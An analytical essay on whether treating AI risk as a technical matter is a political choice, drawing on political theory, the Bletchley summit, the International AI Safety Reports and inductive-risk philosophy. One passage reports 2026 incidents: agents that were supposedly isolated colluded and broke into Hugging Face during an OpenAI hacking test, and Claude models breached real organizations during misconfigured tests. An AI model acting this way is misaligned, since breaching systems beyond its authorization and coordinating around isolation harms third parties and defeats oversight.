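# Whether Framing AI Risk as Technical Is a Political Choice

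## What the claim says and what it would take to prove it

Artificial intelligence can cause harm through misuse, accidents and behavior that its makers did not intend. Governments, scientists and the companies that build AI models often call these dangers technical. They have a practical reason to do so, because states that agree on little else can then meet without arguing about politics, as they did at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Critics answer that anyone who calls the dangers technical has already decided which harms count, who judges them and who bears the burden.

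The argument depends on the meaning of two terms. A technical framing presents a question as one that evidence and engineering can settle without ranking values or interests. A political choice is a choice among real alternatives that distributes benefits, burdens or authority, and on which reasonable people disagree. An engineer working alone and in good faith can make a political choice, even if no parties or elections are involved.

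### One release decision

Suppose a company has trained a model that might help someone with no laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen. Should the company release it?

Part of the answer is factual. A researcher could recruit novices, randomly give one group the model and the other an ordinary internet connection, and count how many in each group complete harmless stand-ins for the real steps. The relevant figure is the difference between the groups, which estimates what the model adds, because textbooks and search engines help novices too. The estimate will be rough because few people will take part, the stand-ins are easier or harder than the real steps, and a volunteer with a free week poorly represents someone with a year and a motive. But these are ordinary measurement problems that better evidence reduces.

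Now suppose the trial goes well and everyone accepts the result. Say the model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, to use invented numbers. People can't decide whether to release the model from those figures alone. One person may see a doubled risk of an epidemic, while another sees a tiny increase from a model that helps thousands of biologists look for treatments. They agree about every fact in the trial but disagree about how much danger a company may impose on strangers for the sake of a benefit.

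The company also has more options than yes and no. It could release the model to everyone, train it to refuse biological questions, give access only to vetted laboratories, or keep it in-house. A blanket refusal denies answers to students and honest researchers. Vetting favors established institutions that can produce the paperwork. Open release puts the risk on people who never used the model.

The distinction between fact and acceptability is clear enough to start with, but the two overlap. A researcher must decide how much evidence to require before reporting a danger, and that depends on how bad a false alarm or a missed danger would be. Philosophers call this inductive risk.

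Isaiah Berlin explained when a question is purely technical in the 1958 Oxford lecture that *The Administration of Things* quotes. "Where ends are agreed, the only questions left are those of means," he said, and experts or machines can settle those. Everyone in the pathogen case agrees on the end of avoiding an epidemic. But that agreement doesn't settle how much medical research to give up for how much reduction in risk, which is what the company has to decide.

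### Three meanings of "technical"

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "technical" in three ways. They call a question technical when evidence can settle it, as with the novice trial. They also call it technical when somebody has assigned it to scientists or engineers. And diplomats call a meeting technical when the participants have agreed not to discuss policy.

These can easily occur separately. If a panel of virologists votes on whether the doubled risk is acceptable, the job is technical only in that it was assigned to technical experts. Their superior knowledge of the pathogen gives them no special insight into how much danger a bystander should tolerate. A ban on policy talk is different because it is a rule of procedure. Delegates who may not mention export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips abroad, can still debate what failure rate makes a safeguard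 good enough. That is a value judgment about what matters and how much, which evidence alone cannot settle.

Arguments go wrong when a speaker shifts from one use of "technical" to another. If experts are handling an issue, it does not follow that evidence will settle it, still less that other people have no stake in it. Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. Showing that governments bargained over the seats on a panel does not show that the panel got its measurements wrong.

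### Three versions of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that calling a meeting technical has political effects, because it changes who attends, what they may raise and what their governments later have to defend at home. Proving this requires comparing attendance lists, agendas and outcomes, ideally from two meetings of the same states on the same subject, only one of them billed as technical, or from a single forum before and after it changed its billing. Such cases are rare, and they can mislead. Governments may call a meeting technical because they have already decided to keep it small, in which case the label reflects that decision and has no effect of its own. This version of the claim doesn't accuse anyone, since a diplomat who says the label gets rivals talking is also making it.

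The middle version holds that nobody can draw the line between safe and unsafe, or between technical and political, without a value judgment. The evidence for it comes from procedures, and motives are irrelevant. It is true of a test or a report if, at some step, two competent people who accept all the same data could still disagree. A defender of the technical framing can rebut it by showing that the participants had already agreed on an end precise enough to determine the answer, which is Berlin's condition.

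Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) develop this version in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve the vagueness in what people mean by a safe system, and they distinguish normative uncertainty from normative indeterminacy. Under normative uncertainty, the system has yet to learn features of its environment that it needs in order to behave well, so more data helps. Under normative indeterminacy, no prior standard or consensus exists for the setting, and data will not produce one. They also use the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, which is a choice between options that matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better. Chang had a single person in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to many stakeholders with different interests and unequal power, and they argue that weighing the options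 then becomes political.

Trading medical research against a slightly lower chance of an epidemic looks like a choice of this kind. But the argument is conceptual, so it shows that indeterminacy is possible without showing how many actual decisions about AI safety involve it. Finding that out requires checking each test individually.

In the strong version of the claim, the label hides these judgments and serves particular interests, which is much harder to prove. A critic has to identify the value judgment, show that the people who made it did not disclose it, and show who came out better than they would have under a different decision. Disclosure is easy to overlook. If a report states on its first page that it covers only certain systems, and explains why, its scope may still favor somebody, but nobody has hidden anything. Benefit is also unreliable evidence, because companies sometimes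 profit from rules they fought.

The strong version implies the middle one, since there must be a judgment to hide. But the weak version can be true when the middle one is false, because a meeting on a purely factual question can still shut people out. The versions are easy to confuse. AISIG's blog post *Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political* argues that deciding what counts as safe AI is a political choice because it means ranking efficiency against privacy, or sustainability against growth. That supports the middle version. The post also says that decisions now rest with big technology companies and states while the risks fall across society. This claim about who gains may well be right, but the post gives no case in which a technical label produced or concealed that concentration of power.

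### How decisions leave politics

Political scientists call the process the critics suspect depoliticization, which means moving a decision out of open political contest by handing it to experts, binding it to a rule or presenting it as having no alternative. Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, call these tactics institutional, rule-based and preference-shaping. In the pathogen case, a minister uses the institutional tactic by handing the release decision to an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A company uses the rule-based tactic by promising in advance to withhold any model above a given test score. An official uses the preference-shaping tactic by announcing that foreign rivals will release such a model anyway, so there is nothing left to decide. In each case someone still makes a choice, whether by appointing the institute's staff, setting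 the score or judging that the rivals can't be stopped.

Depoliticization can happen openly. Flinders and Buller note that government ministers have championed it, and that the World Bank and the United Nations have promoted it as a way for developing countries to strengthen the state and win credibility with markets. This is a problem for the strong version of the claim, because a minister who publicly announces a handover has not hidden it, though the judgments made afterward may be harder to see. *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, published in Policy & Politics, objects that the leading studies, including Flinders and Buller's, concentrate on state actors, mainly ministers, and arguably ignore everyone else. That is a serious omission for AI, since the companies write many of the rules that bind them.

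The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider looked at an earlier step, how the list of options is set. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, he argued that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." Opponents rarely agree on what the issue is, he explained, because whoever picks the issue picks the conflict, and each conflict allocates power differently. He wrote in *The Displacement of Conflicts* (1960) that "some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out."

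When the debate is about whether to release the model, it leaves out other questions, such as whether anyone should train models on pathogen data at all, or who pays for vaccines if the company guesses wrong. Schattschneider accepted such omissions. He thought that a democracy survives by managing its conflicts, most of which never become significant, and that institutions exist to choose among them. Every agenda leaves something out, so a critic who finds an omission in a technical agenda still has to say why it matters.

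The example usually cited is *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1994, first published in 1990), by the anthropologist James Ferguson. Ferguson studied the Thaba-Tseka development project in Lesotho, which failed to meet its own goals but strengthened the state's presence in the region. Agencies and experts turned poverty and powerlessness into "technical" problems they could offer to solve. According to the book's own summary, reproduced in Logan Cochrane's *Quotes on the construction of "development"*, such projects present an image of social life that denies politics and, to the extent that it succeeds, "suspends its effects".

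According to the University of Manchester's *Two contrasting anthropological approaches to development*, Ferguson attributed such outcomes to "instrument effects", side effects that no planner had aimed at. Critics of technical framing can use this idea to argue that the framing serves particular interests without having to prove that anyone planned it. But they would still have to explain why the framing persists. Gilman and Ticktin, who interviewed Ferguson in 2013, summarized his thesis as the claim that extending bureaucratic power is the latent function of development, and that this explains why the practice continues despite its failures. To apply that reasoning to AI, critics would have to show not only that large laboratories benefit from technical framing, but that it persists because they benefit. A competing explanation is that it persists because rival governments will not talk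 on any other basis.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt had made the most sweeping argument decades earlier, in a 1929 lecture. In *The Concept of the Political*, he says Europeans had spent four centuries looking for neutral ground. They moved the center of their intellectual life from theology to metaphysics, then to morality, then to economics, but came to fight over each new subject too. Technology seemed to end the search, because purely technical problems have "something refreshingly factual about them". But Schmitt argues that any party can use technology as a weapon, so "precisely because it serves all, it is not neutral", and that no political answer follows from technical principles alone.

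Readers who borrow from Schmitt should know that he supported Hitler in 1933. Mouffe (1999), in *The Challenge of Carl Schmitt*, calls him an adversary but recommends reading him for what liberal democrats can learn. The lecture has a fairly narrow use here. It supports the middle version of the claim, because facts about what a model can do don't determine who should have it, but it gives no reason to doubt those facts. A measurement of how much the model helps novices may be correct, and useful to governments that distrust each other, even if each uses it for its own ends. Schmitt also declined to call his sequence of historical stages a law.

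### When the claim is more than a truism

Dobbe and colleagues credit four decades of research on science and society with the insight that "any and every technological system is political". One objection is that, taken at face value, this makes it uninformative to call technical framing political. If every choice is political, the label applies as much to the typeface in a safety report as to the decision to release the model.

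The objection succeeds against the sweeping form of the claim. Schattschneider had already warned that politics loses its meaning once people give every issue the same weight. But the claim becomes informative when a critic can name an alternative that somebody rejected and say who gained or lost as a result.

The researchers ran the pathogen trial on novices, but they could have recruited trained biologists. The model may add little for novices, who fail at the bench whatever instructions they get, and a lot for a trained person who lacks one step. If so, a developer that tests only novices would clear a model it would have held back after testing biologists. The developer would gain, and people exposed to a skilled attacker would lose. Testing novices may still be the right call, perhaps because there are so many more of them, but the disagreement is now about something definite, and evidence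 bears on it. The researchers also chose to report the results as percentages rather than fractions, but it would be silly to call that choice political, because nobody gained or lost from it.

The reply needs three conditions. First, somebody must have proposed the rejected alternative, or could have adopted it with the time, money and knowledge they had. Otherwise a critic could call any decision political by imagining a better world. Second, the critic has to measure gains and losses against that alternative, since a company that profits from one test might have profited just as much from the other. Third, there has to be room for reasonable disagreement. If a research assistant mixes up the two groups in a trial, throwing out the trial hurts whoever liked the result, but no one could sensibly defend keeping it.

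## Choosing which harms count as AI risk

Before any report, test or meeting, someone has to decide its scope, meaning which systems, harms and kinds of evidence it will cover. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot to sort emergency patients by urgency. If the hospital orders a study of the AI model inside the chatbot, the evaluator will count the model's wrong answers and suggest retraining it or filtering its output. If the hospital orders a study of the whole emergency desk, the evaluator will also check whether nurses overrule the chatbot when it is wrong and whether they have time to, and may recommend adding a second nurse.

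The choice of harms and evidence narrows the study further. A hospital that asks only about deaths won't learn whether patients who speak little English wait longer. If it also accepts only published trials as evidence, complaints from those patients won't count even when they reach the evaluator. By this point, most of the possible remedies have been ruled out without debate.

### How the British government set the scope at Bletchley

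The British government went through these steps in public before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its guidance note, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), named the summit's subject as "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day, plus a few specialized systems with dangerous capabilities.

The note's broad definition of AI safety covered physical, psychological and economic harm, at any scale from one person to the whole world. But officials limited the summit to misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. They left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and national governments, explaining that they didn't want to duplicate work already under way.

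Small changes in wording greatly changed which models counted as "frontier". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, four AI companies that launched an industry body in July 2023 defined frontier models as ones that *exceed* the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that excludes every model already on the market. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of governance. The British wording, "match or exceed", partly answers his objection because it included the best models then available, but a model still falls out of scope once better ones overtake it, however many people still use it.

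In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognized that AI poses significant risks in housing, employment, health and justice. They called fairness, privacy and bias mitigation, among other issues, "critically important". They then singled out "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, and agreed on an agenda to identify those risks, build a shared scientific understanding of them, and write national policies to match. For the other harms, they promised cooperation in general terms and welcomed work elsewhere.

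On the second day the countries agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and the UK commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The mandate, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), limited the writers to a "narrowly defined scope". They would summarize existing research, produce no new material, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Such a synthesis depends on what other people have chosen to study, so if nobody has funded research on a harm, the writers can point out the gap but can't fill it.

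The summit's discussions covered more harms than the guidance note, and the remedies proposed depended on the harm. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists AI's diffusion through society as one of the four main risk categories discussed, alongside misuse, unexpected capabilities and "rogue AI". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarizes each roundtable's conclusions. The group on loss of control considered rigorous testing in secure environments and tighter restrictions on frontier development, perhaps including a pause in parts of it. The group on society wanted governments to apply existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property, use their own purchasing power, and bring citizens onto advisory boards. These remedies are not interchangeable, because a pause in training larger models would not fix a biased hiring tool that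 employers already use, nor would privacy law stop a model that evades its operators.

The government also had a real alternative to the scope it chose. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants disagreed about which risks to put first, and that they wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. Because people could hold either view without more data, the choice of scope was political in the sense used here, though the government had announced it in advance and given its reasons.

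### What the two editions cover

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, came out in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed in February 2026. The British government commissioned the first edition and, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the second. Its AI safety institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, supplied much of the secretariat for both. The writers had full discretion over the content.

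| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Harms with a section in both | Fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliability, loss of control, effects on jobs | The same |
| Harms with a section in one edition only | Bias, privacy, copyright, environment, market concentration, the global gap in AI research | Loss of human autonomy |
| Remedies | "Technical approaches to risk management", including technical methods for privacy | "Risk management", including companies' practices, technical safeguards and the resilience of society |
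| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Countries that nominated advisers | 30, including the US and China | China is on the list, the US is not |

The 2025 edition went well beyond what the Bletchley mandate required. For example, it covered copyright, which is hard to see as a risk specific to frontier AI. The writers widened the scope they had inherited, then narrowed it a year later. That counts against the suspicion that the British government dictated the list of harms.

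Bengio wrote in his foreword that, after consulting widely, the team decided to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because uncertainty there is greatest and careful analysis most useful. He also wanted to complement other efforts, including a new United Nations scientific panel with a wider scope. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, and this edition is narrower.

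These reasons are sensible, but they don't produce this particular list. If uncertainty is the test, fake intimate images should be a weak candidate, since the team describes their occurrence as well documented, yet the list includes them. It leaves out the environmental impact of running ever larger models, even though that impact grows as frontier models advance. Competent editors could have chosen a different list from the same literature, as the same project did one year earlier.

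The range of systems covered also changed. The UK government's *Frontier AI Capabilities and Risks Discussion Paper* (2023), written for the summit, excluded the image generator DALL·E 3 as a narrow system that could not perform a wide enough variety of tasks. The 2026 edition lists DALL·E 3 in its table of general-purpose AI. This difference in how the same product is classified would matter to anyone worried about fake intimate images.

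A report can include a fact without treating it as a harm. In their chapter on capabilities, Bengio and colleagues note that current systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data, and they present this as a limitation of the technology. In a section on bias, the same finding would count as a harm to the people who speak those languages, and a reader would ask who owes those speakers a remedy.

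The United States supported the broader 2025 edition and had a nominee on its advisory panel, Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce, but it declined to back the narrower 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed. American universities and companies still took part, and neither edition claims to represent the views of the governments that supported it. Diplomats like a narrow scope because it gives governments less to disagree about, but this case doesn't support the idea that dropping bias and the environment keeps every government's backing. The change of administration in Washington in January 2025 may well explain the American decision better than anything in the text.

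### Dobbe's objection from system safety

Roel Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology and the lead author of the paper on hard choices, replied to the 2025 edition about a week after it appeared, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). The edition listed many harms, but Dobbe still thought it too narrow because of how its writers had defined the source of those harms.

He argues from system safety, a discipline that manages hazards in systems that depend on software, such as aircraft. It studies machines, operators and organizations together. Its pioneer, Nancy Leveson, holds that safety belongs to a whole system in its surroundings and never to one component. The report's glossary defines a system as one or more models combined with parts such as a user interface or a content filter. This definition leaves out the people who use the system, their employers and their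 working rules. The glossary then defines safety as avoiding harmful outputs.

Dobbe answers that a study of outputs can establish only reliability, or how dependably a component does its job. Reliability is not enough for safety, because a very accurate face recognition system can help a malicious operator persecute people more efficiently. It is also not always necessary. Weather models get forecasts wrong, yet planes fly safely because crews update the forecast with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes. An engineer who tried to make flying safer by studying only the weather model would miss most of what already keeps passengers safe.

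Dobbe writes that a narrow definition of the system excludes interventions such as work protocols, training requirements and outright bans. It also shifts blame away from developers. The 2025 edition describes malfunctions as causing "unintended harm" even when users mean well, but once developers know that a model invents facts, the harm is foreseeable to them, and an ordinary user is in no position to catch it. Dobbe concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that, for many safety-critical jobs, the logical choice is a simpler system built for the purpose.

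Dobbe concedes that the 2025 edition describes system safety approaches at the start of its chapter on remedies, but he objects that the executive summary omits them and that they have little influence on the rest of the edition. His objection is about emphasis, and it is fair given the chapter's title.

The larger argument is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Aviation engineers know the aircraft, the crew and the airspace, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know which emergency desks will use it. Dobbe takes this as a reason to keep such models out of dangerous work. But someone could accept all his premises and conclude that the model needs more attention, because it is the only part every deployment shares.

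The point is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't recall them, and users can run them where nobody is monitoring, so there may be no operator to train or protocol to enforce. Their built-in safeguards are also easier to remove. The main point of control is therefore the decision to release the model, and a company can't make that decision well without measuring what the model can do by itself.

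The 2026 edition moved somewhat toward Dobbe's position. It dropped the word "technical" from the title of the chapter on remedies and added a section on how society can absorb and recover from AI-related harm. Dobbe is listed as an informal reviewer, though that doesn't show he caused the change. In one year, the range of harms shrank while the range of remedies grew, so it is too crude to call either edition "narrow" or "broad".

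### Whose terms, and whose existence

Other critics object mainly to experts being the ones who draw the boundary. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, made this case in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They argued that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count and which values a safe system should serve. Their objection would still apply if the same people decided to add a chapter on bias.

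Nelson later served as a senior adviser on both editions of Bengio's report, but the chair and the writing team decided what to do with her advice.

Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, challenged the usual meaning of "existential" in a speech in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit. She asked whether the threat is not existential for an old man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. People who study existential risk mean a threat to the survival or future of humanity, which is a far larger harm, so in one sense she changed the subject. But her question was about whose perspective people judge severity from, and some summit participants also used the word more broadly. The roundtable on society concluded that known frontier AI poses "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". On the same day, the roundtable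 on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk. Both groups could be right, because they were using the word for different things.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organization that investigates automated decisions, has argued that stories about long-term risk draw attention away from the people whom existing systems already harm. This is an empirical claim about limited attention, and researchers could test it by tracking money, staff and legislation. Participants at the Bletchley summit replied that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on existing harms. That is true in principle, and the summit didn't stop the Council of Europe from negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights in 2023 or the EU from finishing its AI Act. But bias lost its section in the edition of the report that put emerging risks first. Whether this leaves people harmed by biased systems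 worse off depends on whether another body takes up the work and whether governments listen to it.

### A definition wide enough for everyone

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) want to remove the boundary between these harms. They count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, so work on privacy and work on bioterrorism both qualify. They think many AI safety researchers would probably agree, but some researchers and organizations speak and act as if the field dealt only or mainly with future catastrophes, and some authors treat it as a branch of safety engineering.

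They give two reasons for taking the definition seriously. One is that it fits the research better. Most technical safety work uses existing models and applies to many harms at once. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so it is odd to put the two problems in separate fields.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's other reason for the definition is that it should prevent more harm. They imagine three research communities. One ranks projects and experts purely by how much harm they would help prevent, another considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering methods. The last two rule out some useful projects before comparing any, so they should do worse. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the worry that work on catastrophes would suffer by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority. It will still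 come first if it prevents the most harm, though they suspect that it won't.

Ranking projects by the harm they prevent is hard because somebody must weigh, for example, a thousand unfair loan refusals against a small reduction in the chance of an epidemic. Researchers can use evidence to estimate both effects, but not to decide how much each one matters. Under a broad definition of AI risk, people still have to make that value judgment, but they make it when deciding what to fund rather than what belongs in the field. This is an improvement if they argue about the ranking openly.

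The definition also doesn't satisfy the other critics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite Dobbe's earlier work among proposals to treat AI safety as continuous with safety engineering. They think limiting the field to engineering methods would shut out research on governance and on whether AI agents would seek power. They add that questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. So even this broad definition largely excludes the question in Lazar and Nelson's title, about who sets the terms.

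A report has a deadline and a limited number of writers, so it cannot cover every project in a large field. One can accept Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition and still commission a report on part of the field, provided that nobody presents it as covering the whole. The 2026 edition mostly meets this condition. It lists its scope, focus and omissions on a page near the front, so its writers did not hide their choice. The title is less clear about the scope, and a minister who hears that the *International AI Safety Report* does not cover discrimination may reasonably conclude that discrimination is not a safety problem.

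### What a wider scope would have changed

Comparing the two editions shows that narrowing the scope changes which findings and remedies reach the reader. The 2025 edition had a section on technical methods for protecting privacy. The later edition dropped that section along with the topic of privacy, even though nobody had found that the methods didn't work. Restoring bias would not change any measurement of how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, or how many software flaws an agent can find, so the narrower scope doesn't make the report less accurate on those questions.

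The hazards that remained are real. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. METR, which evaluates AI agents, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

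Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as having no clear path to regaining control, and neither case meets that definition. But their evidence stopped before December 2025, and within eight months agents were attacking companies that had nothing to do with the tests. Anyone who dismissed cyberattacks and runaway agents in 2023 as a distraction from real harm has to explain these events.

The incidents also support Dobbe's argument. An investigator who looks only at the model will recommend training it to leave other people's computers alone. That is worth doing, but in Anthropic's case the people who configured the tests had made mistakes, and in OpenAI's case the barriers between agents failed. An investigator who treats the test environment and its staff as part of the system will also ask who checked the network settings, who was watching the agents' messages, and who had the authority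 to stop the run. These questions concern the same harm, so asking them doesn't require adding bias or copyright to the list of risks.

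## Value judgments inside risk measurements and thresholds

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), by the philosopher Richard Rudner, argues that value judgments enter scientific procedure itself. Rudner thought it too easy to point out that scientists choose their topics, since everyone could agree and call that choice pre-scientific. His argument challenges defenders of technical framing who admit that choosing which harms to study is political but insist that measuring them is not.

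Rudner made the argument from inductive risk. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves one completely, so how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. An inspector should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that they would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves how sure they needed to be.

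### Judgments made before there is a result

Rudner wrote about the value judgment a scientist makes in accepting a conclusion. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found the same kind of judgment earlier in the research process, using studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

A toxicologist first has to choose a significance level, which determines how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats counts as real. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. The toxicologist can reduce both kinds of error only by running a better experiment, and a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. False alarms lead to needless regulation that industry pays for, while missed dangers harm public health.

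Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the most influential dioxin study in 1978. Pathologists have evaluated its slides of female rat livers at least three times and counted a different number of tumors each time. In 1990, seven pathologists working at the request of the paper industry could not agree on how to classify some growths, so they voted. Their count made dioxin look less dangerous, and Maine relaxed its rules. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, but calling them all malignant will raise false alarms.

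Most of the borderline growths were in the livers of heavily dosed rats, and the pathologists could recognize those livers by other signs of poisoning. Concealing which rats received dioxin would help if the borderline cases were instead spread evenly across the groups.

Douglas argues that values can help scientists decide how much evidence to require, but never count as evidence. Disliking the chemical industry, for example, doesn't justify classifying a growth as cancer. So finding a value judgment in a safety test doesn't show that the testers rigged it.

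### Reporting probabilities and hedging

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that if accepting a hypothesis means weighing consequences, scientists should not accept hypotheses. They should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. For example, if a batch of polio vaccine might contain live virus, a doctor about to inoculate a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey. Declaring the batch safe or unsafe would serve one of them badly, so the scientist should report the probability that it is safe and let each of them decide whether to use it.

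This reply works well when many people will use the same finding for different purposes. A company deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download needs more reassurance than one deciding whether to share it with ten vetted laboratories. If a tester reports only that the model is "dangerous", neither company learns what it needs to know.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He said that a scientist who announces a probability of 5% is accepting the hypothesis that it is 5%, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Douglas's slides are a bigger problem for him, because a pathologist has already classified the borderline growths by the time anyone calculates a probability. The doctor and the vet can apply their own values when they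 use that probability, but they can't undo the pathologist's judgments.

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) addresses much of this problem. Betz wants scientists to keep their own values out of their findings because he thinks elected institutions should set a society's goals, and he believes scientists can do this if they hedge carefully. They can report a range where the data are ambiguous, run the analysis with several models and significance levels, and state results conditionally. The pathologists could have published one tumor count that included the borderline growths and another that excluded them. Betz's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports follow written guidance on expressing uncertainty.

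Hedging works when the scientist knows which judgments were close and has room to report the alternatives. But every analysis involves hundreds of small decisions, and someone has to choose which to mention. Douglas objects that calling a remaining uncertainty too small to matter is itself a moral judgment. Betz replies that scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. That helps, but how much doubt is reasonable also depends on the stakes, which was Rudner's original point.

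Hedging also makes results less useful. A tester who reports that a model's effect lies somewhere between zero and catastrophe will never be wrong, but the report will be useless. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, hold that inquiry involves unavoidable trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. The trade-off between saying more and being wrong less often is a clear example. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but revives its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, because they have to put their results into a form that policy makers can use. If a ministry wants every model rated low, medium or high, the adviser has to choose a rating even when a probability doesn't clearly fit one.

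Jeffrey and Betz give good advice about how to report a finding, and testers who follow it will hide fewer value judgments from the people who have to act. But their replies don't show that a tester can finish the work without making value judgments.

### How the costs of error set a threshold

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. Let M be the added harm of releasing a dangerous model rather than restricting it (a missed danger), and F the added harm of restricting a safe model rather than releasing it (a false alarm). F includes delayed medical research and the development benefits that poorer countries forgo.

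Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × M. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Restricting is therefore better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

The rule follows from the principle of choosing the option with the better expected outcome, which Jeffrey also used. He noted that someone choosing between two actions needs only the ratio of the differences between them. They can therefore judge how many times worse an epidemic would be than a needless restriction without assigning the epidemic an absolute value.

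Suppose two officials agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. The first thinks a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold for restricting the model is 1/101, or about 1%, and she restricts it. The second thinks a missed danger is 10 times as bad, so his threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and he releases it. They have the same evidence but reach opposite decisions, and more testing will resolve their disagreement only if it moves the estimate below about 1% or above about 9%. At 5%, anyone who thinks a missed danger is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm should restrict the model.

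The rule assumes that M and F can be compared on one scale. Dobbe and colleagues would dispute that for choices that are hard in their sense. An earlier version of their paper discusses Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching system. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs and found that it wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of color. Amazon answered that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for such a high-risk task. Raising the threshold would reduce false matches, but Dobbe and colleagues think the two sides were really arguing about whether the system should protect the customers who had contracted for it or the people whose faces it scanned.

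No formula can settle how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm, but someone will still release the model or hold it back. An official who releases a model that she thinks has a 5% chance of being dangerous acts as if a missed danger were less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not she would accept the comparison. Others can at least ask her whether she believes that.

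People often have no defensible figure for p. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An official following this rule would restrict the model whenever M is larger than F, however unlikely the danger. Jeffrey called minimax the counsel of extreme pessimism and rejected it as a general policy. He admitted that maximum caution is sometimes right, but said nobody had explained when.

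### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a real version of the novice trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a stand-in that makes cells glow green. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

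The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks, which four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

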